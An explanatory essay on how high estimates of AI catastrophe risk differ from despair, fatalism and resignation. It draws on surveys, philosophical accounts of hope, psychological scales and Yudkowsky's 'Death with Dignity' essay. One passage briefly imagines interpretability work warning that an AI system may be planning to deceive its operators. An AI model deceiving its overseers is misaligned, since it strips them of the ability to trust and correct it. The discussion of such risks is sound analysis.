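# Distinguishing high estimates of AI catastrophe risk from emotional hopelessness

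## What separates a high risk estimate from hopelessness?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A few put the chance near certainty, and others put it at one in ten. Quite a few of them also work full time on preventing it. Outsiders often find this odd and conclude that these people either don't believe their own estimates or must be in despair. Both conclusions assume that someone's estimate of the risk determines how they feel and what they do.

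Suppose a researcher works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them. When a friend asks how it will all turn out, she says, "Probably we fail," and the next morning she goes to work. The friend now knows what she expects, but not how she feels or what she plans to do. She could have said the same words in tears or with a shrug, and she could have been planning to quit.

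A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated catastrophe happening by a stated time. A pessimist here is someone whose risk estimate is high, whatever their mood. Despair is the painful loss of hope for something one still wants, so a person who no longer cares whether humanity survives is not in despair, and neither is a person who feels awful but still hopes. Resignation means no longer trying to change an outcome, with or without distress. Resolve is the intention to keep trying, whatever the odds.

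That leaves fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. It is easy to confuse with a high estimate, because both are beliefs about the future, but a little notation pulls them apart. A fatalist holds that

P(catastrophe | people try to prevent it) = P(catastrophe | nobody tries)

where the bar means "given that". The equation puts no level on either side. A researcher who gives 90% if nobody tries and 75% if people do is a pessimist and no fatalist. Someone who gives 5%, and thinks no effort could move it, is a fatalist with a low estimate. The two beliefs do meet at exactly 100%, because a person who is literally certain of catastrophe must also be certain of it given any effort they think possible. At 99% they can already be far apart: a person might say 99% because she expects almost nobody to make an effort that she thinks would work.

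The combinations below use invented figures.

| Combination | Risk estimate | Possible feelings | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate with resolve | 80% | Grief, black humor, sometimes good cheer | Keeps working on the problem |
| High estimate with resignation | 80% | Anguish, or something like peace | Has stopped trying |
| Low estimate with dread | 3% | Fear that keeps the person awake | May join the effort, may avoid the news |
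| Low estimate with calm | 3% | Not much | Gets on with other things, or treats the risk as one job among many |

Dread can be rational even when the estimate is low. In a world of eight billion people, a 3% chance that everyone dies is 240 million expected deaths.

### The number called p(doom)

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. It measures a degree of belief. AISafety.info's introductory page *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that nobody can calculate it from past cases because humanity has never gone extinct. Extinctions of other species and causes of mass death provide some base rates, but the page advises treating them with caution.

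People who discuss these estimates at parties and on podcasts usually don't specify which event they mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, human extinction, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asks its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That threshold is far lower than extinction, but permanent disempowerment might not meet it, because disempowerment need not kill anyone. When a group of AI safety leaders answered a question about "extinction or permanent human disempowerment" in February 2026, one of them put extinction alone below 10%, saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future a bad one. Another would not count a future as disempowerment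 if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Because they define the event differently, two such people could expect the same future and report very different figures.

The time frame matters about as much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press report on an expert panel, says that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If that risk persisted for 75 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all fifteen periods would be 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or about 21%. The total risk would then be about 79%, far higher than a 10% risk by the end of the century. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" without giving a time frame could mean either 10% over five years or 10% by the end of the century.

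A risk estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed the audience at a public conversation at Harvard about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took their question from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer among 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards. Because the attendees had chosen to come to an event about the book, their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that the added instruction may have raised the estimates.

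The clause turns the question into a request for a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if something else happens. Suppose an attendee gives 70% if development goes on unimpeded and 20% if governments step in, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. She might quote either 70% or 45% as her p(doom), and a listener who hears only "70%" will miss the most practical part of her view, that she thinks intervention would cut the risk by 50 points. Someone who quotes the 70% to persuade governments to intervene is far from fatalistic, since she believes they can reduce the risk.

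### How far apart the estimates lie

The February 2026 survey of safety leaders is the newest poll of people close to the subject. Its 59 respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, the full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Even among people who work on preventing such a disaster, most did not think it was more likely than not. The sample is also skewed, because people seldom make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider negligible. Critics objected that the survey drew heavily on one circle of like-minded people.

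For AI researchers in general, the best evidence is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted, which has no "unimpeded" clause and no date. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and opinion may well have changed. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, mentions a repeat in 2024 with results "coming soon".

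Amateur and professional forecasters tend to give lower estimates. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five percentage points to AI. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute also produced an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century, but its participants disagreed widely. Excluding those who answered zero, their estimates ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

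Individual estimates cover nearly the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Paul Christiano at 46%, and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while warning that the definitions behind these numbers differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core concepts of AI safety. Their answers fell into two camps, with low estimates from experts who saw AI as a tool that people can control and high estimates from those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. This pattern doesn't settle who is right. Low estimates may come from not having read the arguments, but the people who read deeply into AI safety may be the ones who found it convincing at the start.

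Other critics object to estimating catastrophe risk at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including harms to privacy and labor rights. Someone who holds this view may have a low p(doom) or may refuse to give one.

### Taking the words apart

AISafety.info recounts an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. The interviewer asked whether that meant a p(doom) of 0%, and she said it was more like 15%. That is three times the median among AI researchers in 2023, so "optimist" clearly describes something other than a probability estimate, and the same is true of its opposites.

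"Doomer", the loosest of these labels and often a hostile one, covers at least three views:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent. Hundreds of researchers and executives, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, signed a 2023 statement making its prevention "a global priority".
- Extinction is highly probable, and trying to prevent it is worthwhile even though the attempt will probably fail. Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think this.
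- Extinction is inevitable and not worth fighting. People use "doomer" this way in arguments about climate change, but few of those who worry about AI hold the view.

Although each view on the list is a bit gloomier than the one above, only the probability changes between "plausible" and "highly probable". The move from "highly probable" to "inevitable and not worth fighting" also adds fatalism and resignation, which no estimate below 100% implies. A listener who knows the word "doomer" from climate politics may therefore hear surrender when the speaker meant only a probability. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed labels based only on the estimate, including "AGI-wary" for around 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He suggests separate terms for what people think should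 be done about building AGI. None of his terms have caught on, perhaps because "doomer" is so useful as an insult.

"Optimist" was treated similarly after Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose launched the AI Optimists website in late 2023. Their essay there, "AI is easy to control", put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* quotes that figure while disagreeing with it. Soares, posting as So8res, replied on December 2 in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (So8res, 2023). He called researchers' ability to inspect every number inside an AI model a "reason for hope", but said that slow progress in understanding those numbers undermines it. "Hope" there means evidence for a better outcome, not Soares's mood.

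In the argument that followed, one reader separated two meanings of optimism and pessimism. In the epistemic sense, a pessimist thinks doom is likely and an optimist thinks it unlikely. In the dispositional sense, an optimist is hopeful and a pessimist is despondent and fatalistic. The reader expected the two senses to be somewhat correlated, since believing that everyone may well die is probably bad for one's mental health, and depression probably distorts judgment. Using the same word for both makes the belief that doom is unlikely seem good because cheerfulness is a good trait. People start to feel that they ought to hold that belief, when they should be finding out whether it is true.

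This seems right, but the dispositional half still conflates despondency, which is a feeling, with fatalism, which is a belief. A person can have either without the other, and a fatalist could, for example, be content.

Another reader in the same discussion separated three senses of the words, namely probability, utility and "steam". Probability is how likely the event is, and utility is how good or bad it would be. Steam is roughly having a plan or a stance that one trusts oneself to carry through. On this scheme, Pope and Belrose consider extinction unlikely and terrible, and have steam for working on AI. MIRI's staff consider it likely and terrible, and have steam for preventing it. A third sort of person puts the risk below 1%, finds the prospect appalling, and has nothing concrete to do about it. Judged by probability alone, this person is the most optimistic of the three, but they may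 well be the most distressed.

Utility needs separate treatment because some people who expect AI to replace humanity would welcome it and consider themselves AI optimists. Most pessimists want the opposite of what they predict, and they often say they would be relieved to be wrong. Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such forecasters would surely like to be wrong if their original forecast still looked reasonable, but that it is less clear whether they would be as glad to learn it had been unreasonable. Even so, having mixed feelings about losing an argument is quite different from wanting the catastrophe.

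The three-way scheme has no place for mood. Steam comes closest, but a person can carry out a plan faithfully while miserable, or may be cheerful with no plan at all. So the scheme needs a separate category for feeling, alongside the estimate and the intention.

Not everyone would call someone a pessimist for a high estimate alone. *What Pessimism Is*, a philosophy paper, defines pessimism as a stance made up of "attitudes, commitments, and intentions" as well as beliefs, and holds that the beliefs must concern outcomes in which the person is invested. The paper also separates pessimism from fatalism and cynicism, so it does not support the idea that pessimists must think effort useless. The researcher at dinner expects a bad outcome and is heavily invested in a good one, but by the paper's definition, her friend would still need to know her attitudes and intentions before calling her a pessimist.

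## Can someone expect the worst and still hope?

Suppose the researcher at dinner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%. Most philosophers who write about hope would say she can still hope, though her friend may doubt it even if he accepts that she goes to work anyway.

They usually begin from what they call the standard account, on which a person hopes for an outcome if they want it and believe that it is possible but not certain. If p is the probability they give to the outcome, the belief half requires only that

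0 < p < 1

In 1969, J. P. Day defined hope as requiring "some degree of probability, however small". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) reports that nearly every other account also sets no minimum probability. By Day's definition, the researcher has hope because she wants humanity to survive and gives it a 5% chance. She would still have hope if she put the risk of catastrophe at 99%, since that leaves a 1% chance of survival.

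This fits the way people talk about illness. Stonestreet's *How We Hope*, a review of Adrienne Martin's 2014 book of the same name, describes Martin's example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who have run out of standard treatments. Each joins an early trial of a drug, knowing it has a 1% chance of helping. Both hope for the cure. They don't have to be optimistic to do so, and it would be strange to tell them they must have misunderstood the odds.

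Some philosophers support the friend's view. Descartes thought hope includes a tendency to see the hoped-for outcome as likely. Hume thought hope and fear were both mixtures of joy and sorrow, with joy stronger in hope and sorrow stronger in fear, so the researcher's state at 95% would probably count as fear with some joy in it. A few present-day philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, think hope is rational only if the outcome is probable enough.

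The standard account, by contrast, makes hope too easy. It implies that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk lie at opposite ends of the scale, both hope that AI spares humanity as long as they want it to. It also implies that nobody who wants a good outcome can despair of it unless they are certain it won't happen, but people plainly do despair without that certainty.

### Same odds, different attitudes

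The stock example comes from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. In the version in *The Focus Theory of Hope* (Chignell, 2022), Andy and Red share a prison cell. Both think escape is possible but very unlikely, and both want it equally badly, yet Andy hopes and Red despairs. If that can happen, how much someone wants an outcome and how likely they think it is don't determine whether they hope or despair.

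The researcher might have a colleague who also estimates the risk at 95% and also badly wants humanity to survive, but she is hopeful while he despairs. Philosophers have several theories about what she has that he lacks.

Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, thinks that to hope for something, a person must also spend some time picturing what it would be like if it came true. If they fear an event, they picture how things might go without it. On this view, the researcher hopes if she sometimes imagines the world after someone solves alignment, or the sequence of lucky breaks that might get us there. The view implies that her despairing colleague never does this, but he might. A despairing person can picture in great detail what he has given up on, and doing so may be what makes the despair hurt.

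Bovens also distinguishes hoping from being hopeful, which may be more useful to pessimists than the imagery. He imagines sitting by the bed of a seriously ill relative as the test results get worse. He might then say, "I continue hoping, but I am no longer hopeful." He still wants the recovery, believes it is possible and daydreams about it, but he no longer assumes that things will be all right. A researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 95% could say the same without contradicting herself.

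Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, compares hope to a precaution. A homeowner agrees on a price of $100,000 with a builder but plans everything else as if the bill will be $110,000, because an overrun would hurt. She still believes the price will be $100,000. For Pettit, hope works the same way in the opposite direction. A hopeful person sets aside a discouraging estimate and acts as if the desired outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening. This protects against losing heart. Someone who gives a venture a 10% chance may find the figure so depressing that they stop trying properly, which lowers the real chance further, because the 10% estimate assumed a wholehearted effort. Hope also steadies a person whose confidence would otherwise rise and fall with each day's news.

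None of this requires self-deception, because the researcher can be open about what she is doing. She can say "95%" whenever anyone asks and still organize her week as though success were a real prospect. But Pettit allows that a hopeful person may ask others not to take them through the discouraging evidence, since the hope might not survive it. That request would be awkward for the researcher, because her job is to find out how things go wrong. She would also need to assume the worst, as the homeowner does, when she decides whether anyone should rely on a result, while assuming the best when she decides whether to start a project. She can do this because both assumptions are policies for action, though it can't be comfortable.

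Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves as acting as if the odds were better. They accept the odds and consider them good enough to try. On her own account, hope adds two steps to desire and belief. The person first treats the probability as licensing hopeful activities, such as making plans, fantasizing or feeling cheerful about the outcome. Then they treat their desire as a reason to engage in them. The probability must be based on the evidence, but whether it licenses these activities depends on the person's other aims. For the researcher, a 5% chance might license ten more years of work on alignment, but not telling her parents that everything will be fine. Her colleague doesn't think 5% licenses anything. They can now argue about whether 5% is enough, given what else they could do with those years, rather than about the estimate itself.

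Stonestreet finds a gap in the view that hope involves treating the odds as a license. People sometimes say "I can't help hoping", and they seem to mean that they hope against their own judgment. On this view, it is hard to see how they could hope while believing they have no license to. The despairing colleague may know the experience, if his spirits rise at every promising result and he is annoyed with himself afterwards.

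Chignell's focus theory can account for the colleague, because it makes hope depend on how a person tends to attend to the outcome. Andy and Red both see escape as a one-in-a-million possibility, but Andy focuses on the fact that it is possible. For Red, the improbability "swamps" the possibility, in Chignell's term, meaning that he tends to notice the improbability more when he thinks about escaping. So Red can have hopeful moments after a talk with Andy without having hope, as the colleague does when a good result lifts his mood.

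On the focus theory, hope is distinct from effort as well as from the estimate. Michael Milona, another philosopher, tries to save the standard account by saying that a desire amounts to hope when the belief that the outcome is possible shapes the desire, so that the person tends to act and pay attention as if the outcome might happen. Chignell replies that Red could watch Andy dig month after month, alert to the chance of escape, and still despair. Likewise, the colleague could come to the office every day and follow every new result while despairing.

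The researcher is a harder case for Chignell. Much of safety work consists of listing the ways a plan could fail, so she will often think first about how unlikely success is. Chignell discusses a father who hopes that his children will live to eighty but thinks about it only when something such as climate change threatens them. The father still hopes, because his underlying tendency is to see their long lives as possible. The researcher may be like him, with her work bringing the threats to mind. But Chignell defines the tendency by where someone's attention goes in ordinary circumstances, and being at work is ordinary for her, so it isn't clear whether she hopes according to his theory.

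Ariel Meirav proposes that whether people hope or despair depends on whether they see the external factor as good or bad. The external factor is whatever the outcome depends on besides their own efforts, such as luck, God or other people. For AI catastrophe, it would be AI companies and governments. This probably explains why some people in the field despair, but two researchers who disagreed about whether governments are good would usually give different risk estimates too. People also manage to hope under governments they consider wicked.

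Whichever of these theories is right, the difference between the researcher and her colleague comes from something other than the 95% estimate. The estimate can still affect hope, though. Chignell grants that, other things equal, people are less likely to hope for what they think improbable, because a small chance is easily swamped. Carl-Johan Palmqvist thinks some odds are too low for hope. He holds that the outcome must be a "live possibility", and when he retells the prison story he raises the odds of escape from one in a million to one in twenty. The researcher gives humanity the same one-in-twenty chance, so her hope just meets his standard. Chignell sees no reason for the change, since people often hope at worse odds. The cancer patients seem to support his view.

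### Can despair be fitting?

An emotion is fitting when it suits its object, as fear suits a real danger. If the good outcome really has a 5% chance, the despairing colleague and the hopeful researcher are both attending to something true. Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged won't show that either feels the wrong thing. But the colleague's despair may also rest on fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will affect the outcome. If that belief is false, that part of his despair is misplaced, even if his 95% estimate of catastrophe is exactly right.

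Hope isn't always the better attitude. Bovens points out that someone who keeps hoping that a partner will stop drinking may stay when they ought to leave, and that peasants who hope for a better harvest next year don't revolt. Chignell adds that an all-consuming hope for something very unlikely can lead people to ignore likelier outcomes or skip precautions, though he thinks a very ill patient might do well to cultivate such hope. A researcher who fervently hopes for a last-minute technical breakthrough might neglect the political work that would buy more time. She might do better to despair of the breakthrough while still hoping that catastrophe can be avoided.

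Blöser and Stahl argue in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* (2017) that some hopes are rational because they contribute to a person's sense of who they are. Someone who has devoted her life to humanity's survival might have reason to keep hoping for it even if the hope never improved her work.

### Does resolve need hope?

Viktor Frankl's memories of the Nazi concentration camps suggest that hopelessness can turn into resignation. *Hoping and Intending* quotes his description of prisoners who had lost faith in the future. Such a man lay in his own filth, hardly moving, and refused to go to the sick-bay. He "simply gave up." But these prisoners were also starved, sick and exhausted, so it is hard to know how far losing hope caused their collapse or resulted from it.

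People often intend to do things they don't hope to do. In Chignell's example, he cycles to the office for a long meeting his boss has called, fully intending to get there but not hoping to. That only shows that people can do easy things without hope. Albert Camus made the larger claim that a person can live without it. His example was Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill forever. Sisyphus has no hope of a better future, yet Camus asks us to imagine him happy. Camus also conceded that living without hope is nearly impossible.

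Martin's earlier paper *Hopes and Dreams* (2010) helps explain hopeless resolve. She argues that hope has no special power to motivate, and that it fundamentally moves people the same way as any desire they endorse. If she is right, the despairing colleague has the main thing he needs, because he wants to prevent the catastrophe and endorses that desire. He may lack the other help that hope brings, since Martin thinks some ways of expressing hope, such as fantasizing, influence people differently from plain desire.

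Another puzzle is whether a person can seriously resolve to do what they expect to fail at. Marušić's *Belief and Difficult Action* considers people who decide to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, knowing that many who try don't manage it. If they believe they will succeed, they seem to be ignoring the evidence, but if they don't believe it, their decision hardly seems serious. Marušić argues that when the action is up to them, their practical reasons for doing it help determine whether they may rationally believe that they will, so they can sometimes rationally believe it against the evidence. *Promising against the Evidence* applies the same answer to promises.

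Many people who start such work presumably burn out or drift away. On Marušić's view, the researcher may still believe that she will be working on the problem in ten years, because staying is up to her and she has good reasons to stay. Humanity's survival is not up to her, so this reasoning doesn't justify believing that humanity will survive or changing the 95% estimate she based on the evidence.

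Catherine Rioux argues that a person can make a serious decision without believing that they will carry it out, because hoping to carry it out can motivate and justify the same commitment. On her view, the researcher doesn't have to believe anything against the evidence, but she does need some hope if that is what makes her decision serious.

*Grit*, by Morton and Paul, poses the strongest challenge to cleanly separating people's estimates of success from their effort. Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because they lose confidence that continued effort will succeed. Those who persevere show "epistemic resilience", meaning they are somewhat slow to conclude from setbacks that they will fail. An early draft by Paul and Morton (2016) includes one more journal rejection among these setbacks. A gritty person waits for more evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their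 expectations. Morton and Paul think this can be rational up to a point, depending partly on whether the person faces severe poverty or oppression.

If perseverance depends on confidence, a researcher who is only 5% confident of success should find it hard to persevere. This kind of resilience would also make her a worse forecaster, because her estimate would stay too optimistic for too long. But Morton and Paul describe people whose confidence *falls*, and someone who took up the work already believing that it would probably fail has much less confidence to lose. She can also be gritty about smaller things. She may be stubbornly confident that her current experiment will work, and slow to give up on it after a bad month, while still judging the overall odds impartially. She has to keep the two judgments separate to do this, though a long enough run of failed experiments should eventually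 lower her estimate of the overall odds too.

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends the combination in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), a book largely about climate change. She argues that pessimism is not fatalism, and that people who don't expect things to turn out well can still commit to working for a better outcome. This describes the researcher well, except that putting 95% on a bad outcome is a stronger position than not counting on a good one. Someone could be a hopeful pessimist in van der Lugt's sense without a particular number in mind.

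### What the psychologists' scales measure

Philosophers can stipulate that Andy and Red agree about the odds, but psychologists have to ask real people. Their best-known questionnaires combine several things that the philosophers treat separately.

The Beck Hopelessness Scale, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues published in 1974, consists of twenty statements about the future that a person marks true or false. Some are about expectations, such as whether one's future seems dark, and others are about giving up. One statement combines the two: it is no use really trying to get what one wants, because one probably won't get it. The researcher agrees that she probably won't get the thing she wants most, but she doesn't conclude that trying is useless. Another statement is that one can't imagine what one's life will be like in ten years. If she expects the catastrophe within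 the decade, she may well mark this true just because of her forecast, and that will add a point to her hopelessness score.

When Beck's team analyzed patients' answers statistically, they found three clusters, covering feelings about the future, loss of motivation, and expectations. That is close to the division between feeling, effort and estimate. But the answers also correlate well enough for clinicians to add them into one score. Among the people Beck had in mind, many of them depressed or suicidal, someone who expects the worst has often stopped trying too. So the friend at dinner has some reason to worry when he hears a bleak forecast, because he is relying on a pattern that holds for many people.

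It may not hold for AI researchers. Testing it would require comparing their scores on each cluster, because a high total might come from bleak expectations alone. Beck's statements also concern the respondent's own life, and a person can expect to enjoy the next five years while predicting a terrible future for humanity.

Charles Snyder's hope theory, now the most influential in psychology, defines hope by different components. "Agency" is a person's sense of successful determination in pursuing goals, and "pathways" is a sense that workable routes to those goals exist. His Adult Hope Scale covers goals in general, so the researcher could score high because she has finished a doctorate, found jobs and usually gets things done. Critics objected that the scale measures a hopeful temperament more than hope for any particular outcome, and psychologists responded with scales for particular areas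 of life.

A scale like Snyder's, adapted to preventing an AI catastrophe, could give different scores to two people who both say 95%. Suppose the researcher says 95% because nobody has a method that would work. Her pathways score would be low. Suppose her colleague says 95% because he thinks an international halt would work but governments won't agree to one. He can see a route, so his pathways score might be higher than hers, even though he is the one in despair. Snyder's scale doesn't measure pain, so anyone who read the lower score as a sign of suffering would pick the wrong person.

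These measures are consistent with a distinction between estimating a high risk and feeling hopeless, but they count against the stronger claim, which pessimists sometimes seem to make, that the two are unrelated. They can be distinct and still correlated, as height and weight are.

### From 95% to 100%

If the researcher's estimate rises to 100%, she can no longer hope on the standard account, because p is zero. The same is true for Bovens: someone who is certain that a friend won't visit can regret it but can't hope for the visit, unless their mind is divided and part of it doesn't accept what the rest knows. Pettit also requires a chance above zero, and on Martin's account no odds remain that could license hope.

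Chignell's theory gives a stranger result. He thinks a person can hope for an outcome unless she is certain that it is impossible in the deepest, metaphysical sense, since people hope for miracles that they believe would break the laws of nature. But he also says that a hopeful person focuses on the outcome as having some probability above zero. A researcher who is sure that catastrophe will happen may not think that avoiding it is metaphysically impossible, but she does give avoiding it a probability of zero. She could therefore hope only while she wavered from her own estimate.

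On most of these accounts, a person can still hope when she puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% or even 99.9%, but not when she considers it certain. A friend who hears "95%" as "certain" overstates her estimate by only five points, but makes the more serious mistake of thinking she cannot hope.

Even if she puts the risk at 100%, what she can hope for depends on which catastrophe she expects. If it is extinction by 2100, she can hope that it comes in 2095 rather than 2030, and work to delay it. If it is permanent disempowerment, people will still be alive afterwards, and she can hope for them. The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about the Crow nation, whose way of life became impossible once they had to live on reservations. He used "radical hope" to mean the sense that something good would emerge even though everything they had known how to hope for was gone. Radical hope requires survivors,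 so it would not help someone who is certain of extinction.

Her resolve changes too, because certainty has also made her a fatalist, and it is doubtful that anyone can intend to do what they are sure they can't. She could still intend to do the work, just as Sisyphus can intend to push the rock but not to leave it at the top. She might do it out of loyalty to her colleagues or because she thinks it a decent way to spend the time.

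## What did "Death with Dignity" say, and why was it read as giving up?

On April 1, 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. Readers left more than 500 comments, and many of them thought that he or MIRI had given up.

The summary at the top of "Death with Dignity" shows why people read it as giving up. Yudkowsky writes that humanity obviously isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He says that "since survival is unattainable", people should shift their efforts to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

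MIRI had not solved alignment, and Yudkowsky saw no chance that Paul Christiano's proposals would work in time. Chris Olah was studying what goes on inside AI models, and Yudkowsky expected this to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He imagined managers asking what they could do about the warning, and nobody knowing how to build a system that wouldn't do the same thing. The managers would carry on, because they couldn't be certain the warning was right and their competitors were close behind.

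Yudkowsky still thinks Olah's work is worth doing. He considers a world in which managers ignore a warning more dignified than one in which nobody tried to produce a warning. He feels the same way about MIRI's failure. He is sad that Earth will probably be lost, but he would be sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious attempt might have worked.

More than a thousand words into "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival, so an act is dignified to the extent that it makes survival more likely. By that definition, nobody gains dignity by giving up. But most people already know the phrase from medicine. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets terminally ill patients obtain drugs to end their lives, and people also use the phrase for patients who stop treatment and accept that they will die. One reader extended the medical comparison by proposing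 "civilizational hospice", which would begin once nobody could delay the end of the world any longer, and perhaps sooner. Yudkowsky meant something closer to a patient who keeps trying experimental drugs and is honest about what every scan shows.

### Surrender and its denial

Some lines in the essay sound like surrender, and others seem to contradict them.

| Sounds like giving up | Suggests the opposite |
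|---|---|
| Survival is "unattainable" | With enough dignity, "maybe we won't die at all" |
| "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get" | "If I regret my planet's death then I regret it" |
| Yudkowsky is "trying a little less hard, now" | "If you fight marginally longer, you die with marginally more dignity" |

Yudkowsky's clearest denial that he means giving up comes in a series of questions he asks himself. One is whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He answers, "Don't be ridiculous", since that wouldn't improve Earth's odds.

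In the same answer he admits he has eased off. He fought hardest when he thought humanity had about an even chance, and he burned himself out to some degree. Now that he thinks the world is probably ending anyway, he allows himself more rest. So his estimate did reduce his effort, but he was not resigned, because he was still trying.

"Death with Dignity" contradicts itself by calling survival unattainable while leaving a very small chance of it. Yudkowsky allows that he may be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes the problem easier, and that people who had kept working could then take advantage of it. He tells readers not to count on this, because surprises in difficult engineering usually make things worse.

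Yudkowsky comes closest to recommending hopelessness in his advice about emotion. He warns only against investing *all* of one's emotion in a reward one *probably* won't get, but he wants readers to set their hearts on adding a little dignity, which they can achieve. On Chignell's focus theory, this comes close to advising people to stop hoping for survival, because it draws their attention away from the possibility. It is also nearly the reverse of the hope Pettit describes, and elsewhere in the essay Yudkowsky warns against acting as if a plan will succeed. On the standard account, though, he still has hope, since his estimate isn't quite zero.

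Connor Leahy, who was running an AI safety company, defended the advice as "reward shaping", a machine-learning term for giving partial credit for partial progress. If only survival counts as success, someone who expects to fail gets no reward for years of good work. Aiming for dignity lets them take some satisfaction in their progress along the way.

### Wailing and lying

Yudkowsky also asks whether he should go through the streets wailing of doom. He answers that this isn't very dignified, and that anyone who must have a breakdown should have it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. He accepts that people may despair, and objects only to public displays of it, because onlookers would come to associate the belief that AI is so dangerous with people who can't control their emotions. That would weaken the believers' position if an unexpected chance appeared. He worried that listeners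 would confuse a belief with a mood, and his essay became a well-known example of that confusion.

He also rejects pretending that everything is fine. If everyone is going to die anyway, he writes, he may as well speak plainly until then. He also argues, on practical grounds, that if good people lie, they can't coordinate even with one another, because nobody can learn anything from what they say. If alignment researchers spent ten years assuring the public that all was well and then found a plan that needed public support, they would first have to undo their own deception, and people would have little reason to believe them.

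An imagined objector asks whether lying about how much hope there is might bring in enough resources to save the world. Yudkowsky replies that it wouldn't, so the liar would have given up their ethics for nothing. He says the same of extreme acts in general, writing "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be around while things look hopeless.

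This is reassuring only if pessimists are as pessimistic about drastic acts as they are about everything else. One commenter wanted to break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in humanity's chances, the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had tried to prevent. He knew that speaking plainly might make some people desperate, but he writes that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking anyone, and that hadn't worked particularly well either.

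### Was he serious?

Yudkowsky's last question to himself is whether the essay is an April Fools' joke. He replies, "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get that desperate. Asked how to decide which of these to believe, he tells the questioner to work out what is true. He adds that people who are moved by more reassuring experts will probably be happier and less disruptive if they believe them. He meant this as "an easy line of retreat" for readers who might react badly.

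Other readers weren't sure they had understood him. One said they would consider the disclaimer a lie if Yudkowsky really thought things were this desperate, and gave reasons to suspect that he did. In an earlier discussion he had called the situation "incredibly grim", and Soares had written that he knew of no plan with much hope of success. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive, and that he wouldn't be lying if he said he was a teapot, because everyone knows he isn't one. The reader then asked what everyone was supposed to know in this case, which was a fair question because many readers didn't know whether he thought humanity was doomed.

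His use of "0%" also confused readers. He writes that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He must be rounding, because elsewhere in the essay he distinguishes a 0.1% chance from zero, and no project could improve a chance of exactly zero. But he doesn't say how much he is rounding. One reader guessed that he meant zero to about three digits. Another couldn't tell whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001, and saw no reason not to take the zero literally.

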